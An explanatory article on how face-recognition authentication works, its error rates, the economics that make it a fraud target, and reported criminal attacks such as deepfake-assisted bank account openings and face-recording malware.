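# Why attackers target face-recognition authentication, and what threat models its designers should assume

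## How does a face check decide that you are the account holder?

Face-recognition authentication uses a camera and a statistical model to decide whether a person is who they claim to be. People use it to unlock their phones, banks use it to open accounts and approve transfers, and border agencies use it to compare travellers with their passport photos. In each face check, software compares one live face with the stored record of one claimed identity, then accepts or rejects the claim. Police searches use similar models for a different task, which is to identify a face by comparing it with a whole gallery.

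Today the model is a deep neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of parameters, which engineers set by training it on example photographs. The system uses its output to compute a score and accepts the face if the score reaches a threshold that someone has chosen. Passing the check can release money or hand over an account, so people who would gain from a wrong acceptance have a reason to manipulate the model, the picture it receives, or the software between them.

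### From camera to permission

A check starts with one picture or a short burst of them. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it, and the software crops the image to the box and resizes it. Many systems also align the crop by locating a few landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotating the image to put them in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, so its network received about 12,500 pixels whatever the camera's resolution. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) only shifted and scaled the crop, so its network had to handle tilted and turned heads.

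A printed photo of the account holder can be an excellent match, so the system also tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. This test, called liveness detection, happens before the comparison or alongside it and may, for instance, measure depth or require a movement. CITeR (2025), a research centre for identification technology, presents comparison and liveness as separate questions.

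The network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. FaceNet uses 128 numbers and ArcFace uses 512. Pictures of the same person should land close together, and pictures of different people far apart. Both methods scale each embedding to a vector of length 1, so all faces lie on the surface of a sphere and differ only in direction.

The system compares the new embedding with the template, the record it stored when the user enrolled. It usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If both are vectors of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, with three numbers instead of 512, suppose the template is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a new capture gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Another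 face gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the template is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48, an angle of about 61 degrees. The system treats two faces as the same person if their similarity is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 accepts the first capture and rejects the second.

Real angles are similar in size. On a standard benchmark of web photographs, Deng and colleagues found that an image was on average 28 degrees from the centre of its own person's embeddings, while the nearest other person's centre was about 67 degrees away.

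Apple's Face ID shows how the parts of a face check work together to grant a permission. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the camera first confirms that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device. It then projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to create a depth map, and also captures a flat infrared image. The captures occur in random order and the dot pattern is specific to the device, which makes it harder to replay an old recording. The camera system digitally signs the data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, a processor isolated from the rest of the phone, where a neural network computes the embedding and compares it with the enrolled one. Another network, which Apple trained for this purpose, detects photos and masks. If every check passes, the Secure Enclave unlocks the phone or reports a valid match to Apple Pay or the app that requested it.

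### How training separates one person from another

Engineers train the network on photographs labelled by person rather than writing rules for telling faces apart. They define a loss (a number that is large when embeddings of the same person are far apart or embeddings of different people are close together) and adjust the network's parameters step by step to reduce it. FaceNet's training set held between 100 and 200 million face images of about 8 million people.

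Schroff and colleagues trained on triplets: an *anchor* picture of someone, a *positive* picture of the same person, and a *negative* picture of somebody else. Their triplet loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, \lVert f(x_i^a) - f(x_i^p) \rVert^2 - \lVert f(x_i^a) - f(x_i^n) \rVert^2 + \alpha \,\Big]_+$$

$x_i^a$, $x_i^p$ and $x_i^n$ are the anchor, positive and negative pictures of triplet number $i$, and $N$ is the number of triplets. The network $f$ turns a picture $x$ into its embedding $f(x)$. The double bars with the small 2 stand for squared straight-line distance, $\alpha$ is a margin, which the team set to 0.2, and the bracket with the plus sign replaces any negative result with zero. A triplet adds nothing to the loss once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least $\alpha$.

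The three toy embeddings make a triplet. Between embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so it is 0.08 for the same-person pair and 1.04 for the different-person pair. The loss is 0.08 − 1.04 + 0.2 = −0.76, which counts as zero, so the network learns nothing from this triplet. If the stranger's embedding were instead (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), its squared distance from the anchor would be 0.256. The loss would then be 0.08 − 0.256 + 0.2 = 0.024, and training would move the stranger's embedding away from the anchor.

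Most random triplets are uninformative, so the choice of triplets matters a good deal. Schroff and colleagues searched each batch of around 1,800 pictures for negatives that were hard to separate from the anchor. Using the hardest ones early in training could make the network give the same output for every face, so they preferred negatives that were farther from the anchor than the positive was but still inside the margin.

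ArcFace takes another route to the same arrangement. The network learns to sort pictures among a fixed set of known people (85,000 in the largest refined set that Deng and colleagues introduced), and each person has a learned centre, a direction on the sphere. For a single picture the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + \sum_{j} e^{B_j}}, \qquad A = s \cos(\theta + m), \qquad B_j = s \cos \theta_j$$

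where $A$ is the score for the person in the picture and $B_j$ the score for another person $j$. The angle $\theta$ lies between the picture's embedding and the right person's centre, and $\theta_j$ between the embedding and the centre of person $j$. The sum runs over all the other people, and training reduces the average of $\ell$ over a batch of pictures. The letter $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. The scale factor $s$, set to 64, sharpens differences between angles, and $m$ is the angular margin, set to 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right person, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

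During training, the margin makes the right person appear to be a worse match. If a picture is 30 degrees from its own person's centre and 50 degrees from one other person's, the model without the margin would already be nearly certain of the right person, and the loss would be almost zero. With the margin, the loss is calculated as if the 30 degrees were 59, so the wrong person appears closer and the loss rises to nearly 8. Training continues until pictures of one person form a tight cluster with a clear gap around it.

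After training, the engineers discard the list of known people and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings. Deng and colleagues removed everyone who appeared in both training and test data, so their results concern people the network wasn't trained on, as a bank's customers would be. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) still used the method as a widely applied, state-of-the-art baseline.

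### The threshold and its two errors

No arrangement of embeddings separates people perfectly, so a check can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes these rates as FMR(T) and FNMR(T) because both depend on the threshold T.

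Suppose five comparisons of a person with himself score 0.96, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.66, and five comparisons between different people score 0.72, 0.48, 0.31, 0.25 and 0.12. At a threshold of 0.7, the system wrongly rejects the account holder once and wrongly accepts a stranger once, so both error rates are 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 keeps out every stranger but rejects the account holder in two of five attempts. Lowering it to 0.45 always lets the account holder in, but also admits two of the five strangers. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error while the two groups of scores overlap, so the operator has to choose which kind to allow more of, though a better network shrinks the overlap.

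Scores also vary with pose and age. Deng and colleagues found that differences in either widened the angle between pictures of the same person, so the best threshold for neat frontal photos was too strict for harder ones. A threshold set for one network also does not carry over to another. In one illustration, Schroff and colleagues separated their pairs at a squared distance of 1.1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.45. That threshold would accept the stranger in the toy example, who scored 0.48.

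NIST runs the main independent comparison of such software, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. It fixes the false match rate and reports how often each algorithm then fails to recognise the right person. The figures below come from Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, which summarises the results as of 19 October 2026. Neurotechnology competes in the evaluation, but the best and median values describe the whole field, for which NIST lists 451 algorithms, one per developer.

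| Pictures compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo and border webcam | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa photo and border webcam, head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
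| Two border webcam pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border webcam and unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithms are very accurate on well-taken pictures. But the error rates in the last column vary widely, and that variation matters more to most operators than the best result. A service with a million genuine checks a day would turn away about 1,400 people at an error rate of 0.14% and about 131,700 at 13.17%. At the higher rate, many operators would lower the threshold and accept more false matches.

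None of these scenarios uses phone selfies, but the kiosk pictures are probably the closest, since nobody supervises the capture, the head is often tilted down, and some faces are partly out of frame. The product a bank buys may also rank far below the best. In January 2026, the latest Onfido algorithm, submitted by the identity company Entrust, ranked 178th on visa and border pictures, up from 289th, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*.

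Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives the probability that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID as less than 1 in 1 million, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode. Apple's figures for its own hardware are weaker evidence than an outside test, and NIST's evaluation of submitted algorithms does not cover Face ID's infrared camera and depth map.

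### Three places where the check can run

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2023) sort face checks by where the capture and the matching happen. These locations greatly affect what the company can know when it receives a positive result.

An on-device check runs entirely on the user's own phone or computer. Face ID works this way, and Apple says that the face data never leaves the device. A bank whose app requests the check gets no picture or score, and learns only whether the face matched one enrolled on that phone. The bank can't independently verify whose face that is, so it has to rely on whatever earlier step tied the phone to the customer.

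In a server check, the phone captures the face and sends images or video to the company, whose server compares them with a template or reference photo. Zhang and colleagues call this "cross-side" verification. The company controls the template, the network and the threshold, and the customer can use any phone, but the company has to judge pictures from a device it does not control. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the server as trusted and the phone as untrusted, since an attacker may have altered the phone's operating system or even its hardware. They found such checks in 2,213 of 43,422 apps they collected in May 2021, with finance among the leading categories. The share was 6.9% in Xiaomi's Chinese app market and 0.6% in Google Play.

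The third arrangement is a terminal that belongs to the company or agency, such as a border gate. The operator owns the camera and the matching software, and can post a guard beside the terminal. An attacker has to turn up in person and show the camera something, which rules out much of what someone can do at home with a modified phone. However, the operator has to build the terminals, and people have to travel to them.

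### Four occasions for a check

The same software can serve quite different purposes, and a wrong acceptance costs more on some occasions than on others.

At onboarding, when a customer opens an account remotely, the service has no template yet, so it usually compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document. That photo can be years old, and the face image stored in a passport is only about 20 kilobytes, according to *Biometrics for Digital Identity*, a presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2025). The service also has to check that the document is authentic and that the face is live. Grother describes a US government evaluation that tests these two checks and the face match as separate tasks. A failure in any of the three can open an account in the wrong name. The selfie may then become the template for later checks, which would repeat the mistake.

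*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US standard for access to government services, describes authentication as reasonable assurance that today's user is the same one who used the service before. Logging in does not establish again who that person is. The face check compares the user's face with a template from their enrolment. It often runs on the device and is combined with a second proof, such as possession of the phone.

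A face check to approve a payment happens after login. It covers one transaction, so wrongly accepting an attacker may expose only that payment, though the payment may be large. A company can require the check only for transfers above a certain sum or to new recipients, and can run it on its server even if the phone ran the check at login.

Account recovery is for users who have lost their phone or forgotten their password. Temoshok and colleagues set separate requirements for it, including a duty to notify the account holder. During recovery, the user's other proofs of identity are missing. If the service accepts a face instead, one successful check can give the person in front of the camera a new password and a newly registered phone, which they can use for every later login and payment. A recovery check may therefore be worth more to an attacker than a login check, even when both use the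 same network and threshold.

### Why ordinary error rates say little about attacks

Testers measure a false match rate by comparing pictures of different people and counting how often the software mistakes one person for another. Specialists call these people zero-effort impostors because none of them is trying to pass as anyone else. NIST makes the test slightly harder by leaving out comparisons between men and women, but the pairs are still chance pairings from a large collection.

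Grother divides the users of a biometric system into an honest majority and a small share of attackers, perhaps 0.01% or 0.1%, which varies with incentives, opportunity and risk. Attackers choose what they present to the camera rather than drawing a face at random, so it has little to do with the test collection. Grother shows twins and siblings whom leading algorithms accept as each other, without any trickery, with scores that fewer than 1 in 2 million random pairs would reach. He also shows face-swap videos, in which software replaces a moving, blinking actor's face with another person's, and the new face scores high against that person's reference photo.

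When the network accepts a face swap, it is doing what it was trained to do. Both loss functions pull pictures of the same person together, and neither contains a term for whether a picture came from a living face, so a good copy of the account holder's face should land near the template. Raising the threshold does not help much, because a good picture of the account holder can also pass a threshold that the real person can pass. A more accurate network may even accept the copy more reliably, since it is better at recognising the account holder in poor light or at an odd angle.

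To succeed, a false face must pass liveness detection and then score above the threshold, so the chance of success is the product of those two probabilities. Suppose the attacker has a clear video of the owner, so that the second probability is close to 1, and liveness detection misses 2% of such attempts (a number chosen only for illustration). Then about 1 attempt in 50 succeeds. The same product may correctly advertise a false match rate of 1 in a million, although the attack's success rate is 20,000 times that. If 0.1% of checks are such attempts, a million checks contain 1,000 of them, and about 20 get through.

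Certification schemes keep the two measurements separate for this reason. In its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024), the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, lists the false accept rate under biometric performance and the "impostor attack presentation accept rate" under presentation attack detection. The second rate applies only to the kinds of false face that the laboratory showed to a real camera. It does not cover attacks that bypass the camera and feed images straight into the software.

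## Why is a face check worth attacking?

A false face that works once in 50 attempts matters only if an attacker has reason to try that often. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that adversaries have "sufficient incentives" to attack face recognition because companies use it to guard payment apps. They used this argument to motivate an experiment with back doors and did not estimate what an attacker would earn or spend. Some of their examples involve no money, such as a face check that replaces the staff badge in an office building.

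A face check may be worth attacking for several reasons. Passing it can release money immediately. Faces are public, and people can't replace them after a theft. An attacker can repeat a method across many accounts, and perhaps across many apps, because many apps buy their face checks from the same few suppliers. The check may also guard account recovery, where it can override stronger proofs of identity. But these reasons affect different parts of an attacker's budget, and none of them shows whether an attack is profitable.

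### When does an attack pay?

An attacker's expected profit is

$$\text{profit} = N(pV - c) - F$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the share of them that succeed, $V$ the average amount the attacker keeps after a success, $c$ the cost of one attempt, and $F$ the fixed cost of preparing the method, such as equipment and the time spent learning what works. $V$ is smaller than the victim's loss if the bank recovers some of the money or accomplices take a share. The risk of arrest belongs among the costs too, though it is hard to put a price on it.

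In an invented example, a successful attempt brings in V = $1,500, each attempt costs c = $20, and the fixed cost is F = $2,000. At a 2% success rate, an attempt brings in $30 on average, for a profit of $10, so the attacker recovers the fixed cost after 200 attempts. At 1%, an attempt brings in $15 on average and loses $5. If the company limits payments so that V is only $500, an attempt with a 2% success rate brings in $10 on average and loses $10.

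| Success rate | Takings per success | Average result per attempt | Attempts needed to recover the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,500 | −$5 | never |
| 2% | $1,500 | +$10 | 200 |
| 4% | $1,500 | +$40 | 50 |
| 2% | $500 | −$10 | never |
| 4% | $500 | $0 | never |

The break-even value of p is c/V, which is 1.33% for takings of $1,500 and 4% for takings of $500. A defence can therefore make an attack unprofitable while still letting some attempts through. Luck also matters, because an attacker who stops after 200 attempts at a 2% success rate needs four successes to break even and has about a 43% chance of getting fewer. A lone criminal might give up on a method that would be profitable for a gang that kept trying.

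A limit on payments works only while attempts stay expensive. If automation cut the cost of an attempt, c, to $2, an attacker with the 2% success rate would make an average profit of $8 per attempt, even with takings of $500 per success. Card fraud in the UK has moved in this direction. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases rose to a record 3.78 million. One-time passcodes helped push the average down, but criminals responded by attacking many more cards.

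### How the reasons hold up

Passing a single face check can release a lot of money. In the first quarter of 2026, a customer of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, used a face payment to buy a car for 9.82 million roubles, according to Волга Ньюс's *В первом квартале 2026 года россияне оплатили покупки улыбкой 38,7 млн раз*. Most payments are far smaller, but an attacker would aim for the largest one the system allows. As a safeguard, Sberbank's system may also ask for a four-digit code, according to CNews' *Более 10 млн человек воспользовались биометрической оплатой Сбербанка* (2026). India instead limited the amount when, in October 2025, it began to let people approve payments on UPI, its national instant-payment system, with the face or fingerprint check on their own phone. India TV (2025) reported a limit of 5,000 rupees per payment at launch.

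An attacker who passes the check may still get no money, because the bank may block the transfer. In 2025, British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take through online, telephone and mobile banking, according to UK Finance. If later monitoring stopped the same share in the example, V would fall from $1,500 to $450, and an attacker with a 2% success rate would lose $11 per attempt on average. The real effect is probably smaller, since the 70p may include attempts that failed at login.

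Faces are easy to obtain, but some companies market them as if being unique made them secret. NPCI's *UPI Biometric PIN Set (UIDAI)*, a product page from the body that runs UPI, refers to "unique biological features that nobody else can replicate". The article in Волга Ньюс ends by claiming that a face is impossible to forge. Differences between faces keep the false match rate low among strangers, but they do not stop anyone from copying a face from a video. Stolen card numbers are easier to deal with, because an issuer can cancel a card and send out another. UK Finance passed 2.77 million compromised numbers back to card issuers in 2025. A bank can delete a face template, but the customer's next template will come from the same face.

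However, a photo from social media may not be enough if the liveness test asks for movement. India's cybercrime centre warned in June 2026 that fraudsters use video calls and online interviews to get people to blink, turn their heads or speak, and can then make deepfakes from the recordings. *MHA's Deepfake Alert Signals New Front In India's Battle Against Cyber Fraud* (Debroy, 2026) describes the advisory but gives no count of successful attacks. Arranging a call adds time to each attempt. Publicly available images of faces make an attack easier to start, but they are little evidence of how often it will work.

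How widely an attacker can reuse a method depends on where the check runs. An on-device check usually requires the owner's phone, so the attacker must steal or take over another phone for each new account. At a shop terminal, someone has to turn up in person every time. A server check is more exposed, because an attacker can use one modified phone to target many accounts and spread the fixed cost over all of them. But the company may notice and fix the weakness. In the first example, if it does so after 100 attempts, the attacker has earned $1,000 from them, which is $1,000 less than the fixed cost.

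Shared software can make up that shortfall. If the same method worked on five apps for 100 attempts each, the attacker would end with a profit of $3,000. Many organisations can depend on one service. More than 600 entities, for example, use Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which handles about 100 million authentications a day across all its methods, not only faces, according to Zee News' *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). Sharing also helps the defenders, since one improvement to the central liveness test can protect everyone who relies on it. Which side benefits more depends on how quickly the operator finds out about an attack and gets the fix to every app.

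Account recovery seems to be the strongest reason to attack a face check. NPCI lets people create their UPI PIN using an Aadhaar-linked face or fingerprint instead of a code sent by text message. The PIN's security then depends on that check. Suppose an account locks after three wrong guesses at a four-digit PIN. A stranger has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, but if 2% of false faces pass the reset check, a false face is nearly 70 times as likely to succeed.

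A PIN reset may also weaken a payment limit. India's launch limit of 5,000 rupees applied to payments that people approved directly with a face or fingerprint, so a new PIN could approve larger payments unless the service restricts an account after a reset. Kawale (2026) notes in *611 million UPI transactions authenticated using biometrics in June* that India's central bank requires at least two distinct factors for a digital payment. The attacker would therefore still need something else, such as control of the owner's phone. But if a face can replace one factor, the payment's security depends more on the other.

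### How much payment now depends on faces

Russia's Centre for Biometric Technologies counted 33.1 million biometric payments in 2024 and 195.6 million in 2025, according to ПРАЙМ's *В ЦБТ рассказали о платежах по биометрии в России в 2026 году* (2026). Sibnet.ru's *Россияне стали чаще расплачиваться лицом*, citing central bank statistics, reports that their value rose from 21.6 billion to 151.6 billion roubles. Biometric payments are still a small part of the market. Bank of Russia's *Contactless payment methods become increasingly popular in 2025* (2026) reports four billion QR-code and biometric payments combined, so biometrics made up about 5% of that total.

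The growth then stalled for a while. Bank of Russia's *Increasing popularity of biometric and QR code payments* (2025) gives about 60 million biometric payments for the second quarter of 2025, and ПРАЙМ gives 55.2 million for the same quarter of 2026. Growth seems to have resumed since. According to CNews' *532 улыбки в минуту* (2026), Sberbank alone reported 69 million face payments for the third quarter of 2026 and said that 1.8 million of its terminals, or 80%, could now take biometric payments. The average biometric payment in the first half of the year was only about 750 roubles, and Sberbank's customers make most of theirs in food shops.

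In India, people approved 611 million UPI payments with a fingerprint or face in June 2026, or 2.7% of all UPI payments that month. Kawale puts their total value at 25,416 crore rupees (about 254 billion), or about 416 rupees per payment. These figures combine fingerprints and faces, so the number of face payments is smaller by an unknown amount. India is now extending the same on-device checks to card payments, where they can replace one-time codes (Burt, 2026, *India pushes device biometrics across UPI and card payments*).

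The South Korean figures come from Toss, a payments firm that launched its FacePay service in September 2025. The service had passed 2 million sign-ups by late January (김, 2026, *“얼굴로 1초 만에 결제”…토스, ‘페이스페이’ 가입자 200만명 돌파*) and had 9 million by October 2026 (박, *토스, 연말까지 페이스페이 20% 적립 프로모션 진행*). Sign-ups don't show how many people pay with the service, and Toss was offering 20% back on purchases to encourage its use. For China, the 2021 survey of Xiaomi's app market shows how common server checks were among apps, but not how much money passes through them.

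Wider use of face checks gives attackers more accounts to try and more reason to do the one-time work of developing a method. It does not change what an average attempt earns, which depends on transaction limits, liveness detection and what else the customer has to prove. These differ a good deal between a face check in a Russian supermarket and one on a phone in India.

### Who bears the loss

Payment rules usually distinguish *unauthorised* fraud, in which a criminal makes a payment without the account holder's approval, from *authorised* fraud, in which the criminal tricks the account holder into making it. An attacker who uses a deepfake to pass a face check commits unauthorised fraud. A customer who shows their own face to approve a transfer to a swindler has authorised the payment, even though they were deceived about its purpose.

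The bank's records can look much the same in both cases, showing that a face passed the check and money left the account. The customer may then have to convince the bank that the face in front of the camera was fake. This matters most where the law protects victims of one kind of fraud better than victims of the other.

UK banks pay for much of the loss from both unauthorised fraud and scams. UK Finance says that banks refund almost all cases of unauthorised card fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) notes that since 7 October 2024 they have also had to reimburse many scam victims. The duty covers payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts, provided the victim claims within 13 months, and it protects individuals, charities and very small businesses. In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses within its scope. Across all authorised fraud in 2025,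 including payments abroad and by larger businesses, victims got back £354.3 million out of £576.4 million, or about 61%.

These rules affect what a bank will spend on defence. Suppose it faces 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1,500. The yearly loss is $300,000. A liveness test that halves the success rate saves $150,000 a year. If the test costs $100,000 a year, a bank that bears the whole loss should buy it. If customers bear half the loss, the bank saves only $75,000, so tolerating the fraud is cheaper for it.

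That calculation probably undervalues the test, because attackers respond to it. At a 1% success rate and the costs used earlier, an attacker loses $5 per attempt on average, so a rational attacker would stop and the bank would save the full $300,000. But a stricter test also turns away genuine customers, and the bank bears that cost no matter who pays for the fraud.

UK Finance complains that banks are the only sector that has to reimburse scam victims, although 66% of cases start online and another 17% by phone or text. It represents banks, so it has an interest in making other sectors share the cost. But it is right that companies have less incentive to prevent fraud when others bear the loss, and this applies to face checks too. A supplier whose liveness test fails may lose a client, but the bank that bought the test bears most of the loss unless the contract makes the supplier pay for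 the fraud.

Reimbursement does little to discourage attackers, because they keep the money no matter who covers the loss. It helps mainly by giving banks a reason to reduce p and V.

### Deceiving the customer instead

An attacker who wants money from somebody's account can ask the account holder to send it. If the account holder agrees, they pass the face check with their real face on their own phone, so no improvement to the face-recognition network or the liveness test will stop the payment.

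UK figures suggest that criminals make far more from authorised fraud, in which they trick victims into sending the money themselves, than from breaking into accounts. Authorised fraud took £576.4 million in 2025, in 248,070 cases. Mobile banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into an account through the bank's app, took £43.9 million in 25,180 cases. Attacks on face checks can account for only part of that, because it includes cases where criminals used stolen passwords and other details. Adding all the losses from card accounts that criminals took over (£37.8 million) or opened in somebody else's name (£16.1 million) brings the total to £97.8 million, about 17% of the losses from authorised fraud. Banks may also use face checks in places these figures don't cover, but the gap is wide.

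Scams can also bring in more per victim. The average loss was about £2,320 for authorised fraud and £1,740 for mobile banking fraud. Investment scam victims lost nearly £14,900 on average. Romance scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments, often starting with small ones. An attacker who beats a face check may get one payment before the owner notices and locks the account, whereas a scam victim may keep paying for months.

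Loss figures measure what criminals took, not what they spent, which weakens the comparison. A romance scam takes weeks of conversation, so c may be high, and UK Finance doesn't count the targets who never replied. Low losses in mobile banking may also mean that its defences work. If banks dropped their face checks, some scammers would presumably switch to taking over accounts.

Deception is common even in fraud classed as unauthorised. UK Finance reports that criminals often trick customers into revealing their one-time passcodes, then use the codes to register a digital wallet or make a purchase. In a foreword to its report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe a decline in malware and remote access as criminals turn to exploiting human behaviour. They also warn of deepfakes during account opening. Both companies sell fraud protection, but the decline they describe is consistent with the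 loss figures.

The two approaches can also work together. The Indian advisory describes fraudsters who trick a person into having their face recorded, then use the recording to pass the face check. Scammers also need accounts to receive the money. British banks disrupted 12,438 "money mules", people whose accounts move stolen funds, in 2025. An account opened in a stranger's name with a false face could serve the same purpose. The statistics would count the loss as a scam, even though a failed face check helped make it possible.

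For many payments, it is probably easier to deceive the customer than to defeat the face check. But an attacker can try to open an account in someone's name, or recover an existing one, without that person knowing. For a new customer, a bank has no old phone number or spending history to check, so it relies more on the identity document and the face.

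## Which attacks have criminals carried out?

Most of the documented attacks on face checks happened when someone opened an account or applied for a loan. The best-tested evidence comes from a criminal court in Amsterdam. In June 2026 the court sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison, six months of them suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names.

### The Dutch bank accounts

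The man tampered with both the selfie and the identity document that ABN AMRO required at onboarding, according to Security.nl's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, which quotes the judgment. In some applications he sent a selfie that blended his own face with the face on the document. In others he altered the document, either by pasting in a photo of the victim from social media or a data leak, or by blending his own features into the passport photo. A blended face resembles both people, so the software may accept it as a match for either.

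He collected some of the documents by posing as the landlord of an Amsterdam flat and asking would-be tenants for a copy of their ID. The court could not establish where he got the rest.

One careless application exposed the fraud. According to Security.nl's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*, the bank began investigating in May 2025 after it found an account whose passport showed a woman and whose selfie showed a man. The reports of the case don't explain why the check accepted the pair. Perhaps the selfie contained enough of the woman's features to score above the threshold, although anyone looking at it would have seen a man.

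The defendant said he had answered a TikTok post offering easy work, and that a stranger had asked him for photos and videos of himself in return for cryptocurrency (NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts*). He also claimed that someone else had taken over his computer and generated the images (DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). In March the court postponed its verdict and ordered prosecutors to find out when and how the files had reached his phone (Security.nl's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*). Courts have examined few other claims about attacks on face checks in this way.

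The court found 47 accounts, one more than prosecutors had counted, and awarded the bank more than €13,000, or roughly €280 per account. Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation. The full harm was larger, because scammers posing as bank helpdesk staff used the accounts and their victims also lost money.

Two years earlier, a member of the Dutch parliament asked the finance minister about a news story in which hackers copied people's faces and emptied their bank accounts. The minister replied in May 2024 that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024)). Reports of such thefts were then coming from South-East Asia.

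### Malware that records faces

In early 2024 the Singapore cybersecurity company Group-IB described, in *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, a family of malicious phone apps that posed as Thai government services, including a pension app. The apps asked victims to record their faces, photograph their identity cards and enter their phone numbers. They also intercepted text messages, which can contain one-time passcodes. The criminals persuaded people to install the apps and grant the necessary permissions, rather than exploiting a flaw in the phone's software. They then used face-swapping services to turn the recordings into deepfakes.

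Group-IB hypothesized that the criminals carried out the theft on their own phones, where they installed the bank's app and used the deepfake to pass its face check. Group-IB had not documented any such case, but Thai police confirmed that criminals were getting into accounts this way. Neither said how many accounts were affected or how much money was stolen.

A victim in Vietnam lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan in a malicious app. Group-IB linked the theft to the same malware because of the face scan, though it had no direct evidence that the malware was circulating in Vietnam. The loss is well established, but the role of a deepfake in it is an inference.

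The timing suggests that criminals may have built the malware's recording feature in response to Thailand's policy on face verification. The country announced the policy in March 2023 and enforced it from July, and Group-IB's earliest traces of the malware date from early October. If so, the criminals responded within about three months of enforcement. In July 2026 the Bangladeshi government's cyber response team warned of an "active resurgence" and a more advanced Android version (BGD e-GOV CIRT's *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026)).

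These cases are the clearest evidence that criminals have taken over accounts by getting through a face check. The face alone was probably not enough to take over an account, which would explain why the malware also collected text messages and bank details.

### Loans in other people's names

In late August 2024 an Indonesian lender reported that fraudsters had used deepfakes to get through its loan application process. Group-IB investigated and found more than 1,100 attempts, a similar number of fraudulent accounts, and 45 devices used in the fraud. The fraudsters had obtained victims' IDs through malware, social media and criminal markets. They altered the ID photo, for example by changing the clothes or hairstyle, and submitted it as a new picture. On some devices, they used software to feed the app a prepared video in place of the camera's output, a method called an injection attack.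 The lender already had liveness detection and several protections against modified phones.

Group-IB did not publish the lender's losses. The $138.5 million it reports with the case is an estimate for all of Indonesia. Group-IB applied the lender's fraud rate of 0.05% to 166.2 million adults, which gives 83,100 cases, and assumed an average loan of $5,000. Those loans would total $415.5 million. The published figure is exactly a third of that, and Group-IB calls it the damage over three months without explaining the division. The estimate also assumes that every working-age adult is as exposed as this lender's app users and that every fraudulent application ends in a loan.

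The most quoted number in this field comes from Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026), which reports 8,065 deepfake attempts in loan applications to one financial institution between January and August 2025, involving 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices. The report doesn't name the institution or its country, so it may be the Indonesian lender again.

Group-IB's dates are inconsistent. The company says that 1,618 "of those" attempts came between September and December 2024, before the stated period began. If the total covers all twelve months, only 6,447 attempts fall in 2025, which fits the company's statement that 80% came after December. But the count of 88 devices matches the monthly figures for January to August 2025 alone, and another 130 devices appeared in the previous four months.

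Group-IB credits the detection measures it introduced at the end of November 2024 with cutting the number of new devices from 64 that month to 2 in December. But attempts rose from an average of about 400 a month in late 2024 to at least 800 a month in 2025, however one reads the total. The fraudsters may have used their existing devices more, or the new measures may have caught attempts that the old ones missed.

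Fraudsters used just 88 devices to make many attempts, about 73 to 92 per device. The true number of phones may be even smaller, because in the Indonesian case fraudsters ran several copies of the lender's app on one phone, and each copy could appear as a separate device.

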